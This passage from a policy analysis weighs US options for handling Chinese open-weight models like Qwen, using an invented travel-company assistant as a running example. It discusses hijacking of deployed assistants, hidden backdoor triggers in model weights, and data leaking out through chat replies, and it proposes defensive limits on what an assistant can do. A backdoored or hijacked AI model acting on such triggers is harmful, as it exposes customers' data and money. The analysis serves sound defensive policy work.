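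A public list would also help attackers. Someone who had found a way to hijack a certain version of Qwen could look up which companies to try it on. Private reporting to a government security agency would avoid this but would also remove the public pressure that the plan relies on.

The government would also have something to disclose. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to let the public search proposed regulations. This use is fairly harmless, but a notice saying only that an agency uses a foreign model would not distinguish it from using one to read tax records.

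### Safety tests for models from every country

Just Security proposes requiring every model, foreign or American, to pass safety tests before anyone can offer it on the American market. The tests would cover the dangers of hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Testing would continue after approval, and a model could be taken off the market if testers found a flaw they had missed.

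Proposals differ on who should do the testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body would have a conflict of interest if American developers controlled it and could keep out their cheapest competitors. A bill called the Great American AI Act would instead have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. Just Security suggests that a neutral international agency might be best in the end.

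China already requires approval of this kind. Any developer, foreign or domestic, has to show the country's internet regulator that a model meets its strict content rules before offering it to the public. Chinese companies are therefore used to the procedure, and they have a strong reason to follow it at home, where their paying customers are. But Alibaba earns nothing from the travel company's copy of Qwen, so it might not apply in the United States. If it didn't, a cloud company or a group of users would have to pay for the test.

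Hacking and biology tests mainly measure what a criminal could do with a model, and reveal little about whether a customer could trick the travel company's assistant into refunding someone else's booking. Just Security cites the government's preliminary analysis of Kimi K3 as a sign that such reviews are feasible, but that analysis covered hacking ability, and the government published no hijacking results from it. To make deployed systems safer, the tests would also have to check for hijacking, insecure code and hidden triggers.

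The results of a common pass mark could also surprise supporters of a ban. In the public hijacking contest, such a mark could have excluded Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but none of the Chinese models.

Derivatives are a harder problem. If the approval covers only Alibaba's original file, the travel company's compressed and fine-tuned version is untested. If every derivative needs its own approval, the company may put off useful improvements to avoid another test. It could also choose a model too small to need testing, because Just Security, like Anthropic, focuses mainly on highly capable models. Withdrawing approval also has limited force, because somebody has to tell the travel company to stop running its copy of Qwen, whereas a closed model's developer can switch it off for everyone.

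### Bans limited to certain uses

Congress enacted one limited ban in the annual defence law for 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. Contractors may not use that AI on defence contracts, though the section does not stop them from using it for other work. For other Chinese developers, the defence secretary only had to consider issuing guidance to remove models that pose a national security risk. If the secretary issues that guidance, contractors must follow it too.

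Some readers describe the ban more broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises it as also covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general. In *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), the law firm Freshfields also defines it to include companies based in those countries. A cautious contractor may follow this broader reading and stop using Qwen, even though the law requires it to stop using only DeepSeek.

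Freshfields expects contractors to have to certify that they comply. A false certificate could expose them to the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government to get paid. Contractors would therefore have a strong reason to ask their suppliers about base models, but a supplier that uses a banned model would have a reason to lie, and the contractor may be unable to check the answer. Freshfields also says it is unclear how broadly the ban on "successor" models applies.

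The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, security testing, military operations and "mission critical functions", but must take steps to reduce the resulting risk. These exceptions would allow most audits that the department needs. They would be less useful in an emergency like the one at Hugging Face, unless the department had approved a waiver in advance.

A bill introduced in mid-2025 would go further and bar AI controlled by foreign adversaries from all federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. A federal council would first have to identify the systems. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* noted that nobody knew how much such AI the agencies were using.

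GSA has tried two ways of deciding which models to exclude. Its March draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI as systems "developed and produced in the United States". According to the law firm Jenner & Block, contractors could not have used foreign systems, or any component that a non-American organisation had made or controlled. That would have ruled out France's Mistral as well as Qwen. After industry objected, GSA issued a substantially different version in June (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Venable (2026), another law firm, reads the new version as replacing the American-only rule with a bar on models that a foreign government controls and on tools that an adversary government develops, manages or operates.

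The June wording is closer to the actual danger, a hostile government's power over the system. A copy of Qwen on American servers might satisfy it, because Alibaba is a company and cannot reach the copy. However, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the clause's obligations extend to everyone in the model's supply chain, including developers who have not signed the main contract. A contractor that downloaded Qwen for free has no practical way to bind Alibaba to them. It might have the same trouble with the developer of a free American model.

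For critical infrastructure, the House committees would bar Chinese models only from high-risk functions, so the scope of the ban depends on how officials define those functions. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, proposed dividing AI in contract work into incidental uses (such as a feature in an office program), supporting uses, and core uses, which make decisions or produce what the government is paying for. It wanted GSA's clause to cover only core uses. These categories reflect a tool's importance to the contract, which can differ greatly from the damage it could do. An incidental tool that can read every employee's email could do more damage than a core tool that can access only the reports it drafts. An electricity company's billing assistant may be fairly harmless if it runs on a separate network from the grid's controls.

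Power companies and federal agencies would probably replace Qwen with closed American models, which come with a contract and support. These bans would not affect the travel company if it never bids for government work.

### Making the host liable

Axios reported that the order on hosting Chinese models, which officials shelved in 2025, would have required hosts to guarantee security and made them liable for breaches. No host could honestly give that guarantee. Liability alone is more workable, since a host can estimate a possible loss and charge for it.

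If a breach of the travel company's assistant would cost $20 million and has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in a given year, the host would add about $100,000 a year to the rent. It could reduce that amount by auditing Qwen, monitoring the assistant's commands and refusing to host an assistant that can issue unlimited refunds. Liability would therefore give the host a financial reason to improve security, which a notice on a website would not.

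A large cloud company could spread the cost of one audit over thousands of customers and survive a year with several breaches. A small host with $5 million in assets could not pay for even one breach. It might leave the market, or it might stay and accept the risk, because it can lose only what it owns. Its expected cost from a breach is $25,000, so it could undercut a careful competitor. Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage, but insurers would struggle to price the risk of backdoors because there has been no confirmed case.

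The travel company might also become less careful if the host had to pay for the company's mistakes. After a breach, the two would probably argue over whether to blame the model or the company's decision to let it issue refunds. The company could avoid the host's terms by buying its own servers, and fewer outsiders would then notice which model it was running.

Since the 2025 plan covered only Chinese models, a host could also escape liability by moving customers to an American open-weight model, even one that was easier to hijack. A rule covering models from every country would give hosts a reason to choose the safer model.

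### Paying for an alternative

The remaining proposal would support American open-weight models without restricting anyone. Garbarino and Moolenaar want the developers of these models to be able to use federal computers, and want agencies to use the resulting products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The article lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling among the American models. Cotton's letter to Lutnick, which Semafor saw first, also urged the administration to "actively nurture" an open American alternative. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

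Funding domestic models gives firms no reason to hide which models they use, because the travel company could keep using Qwen or stop. It could also make a later ban safer. In case B of the invented example, a ban raised total risk from 10 to 10.75, mostly because 30 per cent of firms hid their use. If half of those firms switched to a better domestic model instead, the total would fall back to 10. If that model's risk also fell from 11 to 9, the total would be 9.2.

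Funding could also make firms less safe. In the example, the domestic model has a risk of 11, slightly worse than the barred one, so a firm that switches voluntarily increases its risk. Money that makes American models cheaper and more capable may not make them harder to hijack. The government could make its help conditional on published hijacking scores, signed files and full records. It could also require developers to publish their training data so that auditors could look for poisoned examples, which they cannot do with Qwen.

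Funding American models could also help cyber defenders. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said in July that it was examining defenders' choice of models. But an American model that firms could run on their own machines to analyse attack logs would take time to build, and until then the funding would not affect the copies of Qwen that firms already run.

### The travel company's incentives

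| Rule | What the company has to do | Reason to test | Reason to switch | Reason to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Record the model and each change to it | Slightly stronger | Little change | Weak, if the list stays private |
| Public disclosure | Name Qwen on its website | Little change, and less reason to question suppliers | Strong | Strong |
| Tests for all models | Use an approved version, and perhaps have its own tested | Strong, if its own version counts | Depends on the results | Stronger if approval is slow |
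| Ban for government and infrastructure | Nothing, unless it wants such work | Little change | Strong, if it wants such work | Strong for suppliers that already have such work |
| Host liability | Accept the host's conditions or buy servers | Strong for the host | Strong, if only Chinese models carry liability | Moderate |
| Public funding | Nothing | Stronger, with another model to compare | Depends on the new model | None |

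Several of these rules would work better together. A regulator that withdraws approval from a model needs a bill of materials to find the firms running it, and a host can't estimate the cost of its liability unless it knows which model it is hosting. Public disclosure works badly with the other rules, because firms that fear publicity keep less reliable private records.

### What a test cannot see

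Cotton's warning that audits give only "limited assurances" is a serious objection to any rule that would let firms keep using Chinese models, especially official approval. If testers cannot rule out hidden behaviour, they may certify a model whose worst feature they had no way to find. Just Security concedes that passing would not guarantee safety but expects it to reduce the risk to "a manageable level", though no published test supports that much confidence about backdoors.

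A certificate could even increase the expected loss if it leads a company to drop a safeguard. In the earlier example, passing the test lowers the estimated chance of a backdoor from 2 to 1.4 per cent. If someone would certainly use the backdoor and cost the travel company $1 million, the expected loss falls from $20,000 to $14,000. But if the company then trusts the model enough to drop a safeguard, and the possible loss rises to $2 million, the expected loss grows to about $28,000.

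The best answer is to limit what the system can do, so that its safety depends less on the weights. The travel company could pass every request for a booking through an ordinary program that returns only the logged-in customer's record. Someone who typed a secret trigger phrase would then see only their own booking. The company could also let the assistant refund up to $50 at a time and $5,000 a day in total, and have a person approve anything larger. If staff noticed a problem within three days, the company could lose at most $15,000 in refunds. That maximum is the same whether the cause is a backdoor, a hijacking or a mistake, so people can agree on it even if they disagree about how likely a Chinese backdoor is.

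Network isolation would block a hidden upload like SilentCall's, because the server could connect only to the booking system and the chat page. But an attacker can still get data out through the chat page by posing as a customer and reading the replies. Restricting what the assistant can look up therefore matters more here than isolating it. A separate program could also check each reply for card numbers or other customers' names before sending it.

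These limits take engineering work and make the assistant less useful. Montgomery's complaint that companies put savings before security applies here too, so many firms might not add the limits unless the law required it. The 2026 defence law is a possible template. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires a security policy for all AI used in the Defense Department, covering data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access, and a task force to develop isolated environments for experiments. Those provisions apply to models from any country. A similar rule for private firms could start with systems that can move money, change records or send data out.

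Limiting what a coding model is allowed to do does little about flaws it writes into a firm's software. Reviewers and scanners will find some, but a skilled attacker would design a planted flaw to get past them. An operator also cannot always limit the damage from a model that helps control a power grid, because the model may need to be able to switch equipment off to do its job. A ban on untrusted models is easier to justify for these uses than for answering travellers' questions.
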